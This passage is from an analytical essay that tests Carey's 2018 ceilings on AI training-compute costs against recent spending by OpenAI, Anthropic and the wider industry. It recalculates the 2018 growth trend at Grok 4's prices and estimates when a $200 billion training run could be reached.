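Two AI developers now spend more on computing each year than the $20 billion ceiling Carey set for a company. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI.

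Most of this money does not go to final training runs. If those runs made up 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026, as they did in 2024, they would cost about $3.5 billion in total across several models.

OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4x a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, close to the rate for the largest training runs. Developers in general could therefore enlarge their biggest runs without devoting a growing share of their chips to them. They could also have made those runs even larger. The largest known data center, Colossus 2, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. If all of it could work on one model, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about a week.

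Industry spending has also passed the 1% of US GDP that Carey allowed for a government project. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP, though that total covers many companies' equipment around the world.

### The 2018 trend at 2025 prices

We can now calculate what the 3.4-month trend would have cost using an estimate for a real training run. AlphaGo Zero used 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2017. By July 2025, 93 months later, compute would have doubled 27.4 times:

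1.6 × 10^23 × 2^(93/3.4) ≈ 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

That is about 55,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $490 million, or roughly one dollar per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, the run on the trend line would have cost about $27 trillion, nearly a year's US GDP.

There weren't enough chips either. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. All of them together, working as efficiently as Grok 4's chips, would have needed about 77 years to finish the run.

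AlphaGo Zero is an extreme starting point, so the lower line that Lohn and Musser used is a fairer test. On that line, the July 2025 run would have needed about one fiftieth as much compute. It would still have cost about $520 billion, more than twice Carey's ceiling for the US government, and used every AI chip in the world for a year and a half.

Grok 4's cost per FLOP can also be used to check Carey's dates. At that price, the line from AlphaGo Zero reaches $20 billion in summer 2022 and $200 billion about eleven months later. Computation cost more then, so the real dates would have been somewhat earlier. Carey's published ranges, counted from July 2018, were early 2022 to early 2023 for a company and mid-2023 to mid-2024 for the government.

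Lohn and Musser's estimate for the chip supply was also surprisingly close. They calculated that a training run on their trend line in December 2025 would occupy every data center accelerator for three years. With the actual stock of chips and Grok 4's efficiency, it would take about four and a half years.

They wrongly assumed that the price of compute would stay roughly constant, but this made little difference. Grok 4 cost about $85 per petaflop/s-day, less than a fifth of the $450 they had assumed. When compute doubles every 3.4 months, a fivefold drop in price lets the trend continue for only about eight more months.

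### The same formula today

Carey's formula can also set a limit on the current growth in cost. Suppose the largest run of late 2026 costs between $0.5 billion and $1 billion. A $200 billion run would cost 200 to 400 times as much, or 2.3 to 2.6 orders of magnitude more. At 3.5x a year, cost grows by 0.54 orders of magnitude annually, so

2.3 / 0.54 ≈ 4.2 years and 2.6 / 0.54 ≈ 4.8 years.

That puts the limit in 2031. The table gives the time left at this rate and at two slower ones:

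| Growth in cost | Years until $20 billion | Years until $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5x a year (Epoch AI's current figure) | 2.4–2.9 | 4.2–4.8 |
| 2.4x a year (Cottier and colleagues) | 3.4–4.2 | 6.1–6.8 |
| 1.6x a year (Cottier's 2023 forecast) | 6.5–8.0 | 11.5–13.0 |

The $20 billion column matters less than it did in 2018 because OpenAI now spends $50 billion a year on compute. The US economy has also grown, so 1% of GDP is now more than $300 billion. Using that figure as the ceiling adds about five months with growth of 3.5x a year.

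The calculation does not predict that costs will keep growing 3.5x a year until 2031, or that anyone will ever train a $200 billion model. It also doesn't predict when growth will slow or how fast costs will grow after that. In 2018 the same formula showed that the trend could continue for at least three and a half more years, but the trend may already have ended by then.

Other limits could slow growth sooner. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, growth in compute could slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

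Developers may also be unable to keep growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI probably used 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world total, which gives them about 80% within five years. To keep growing 4x a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically, the same exception Carey made in 2018.
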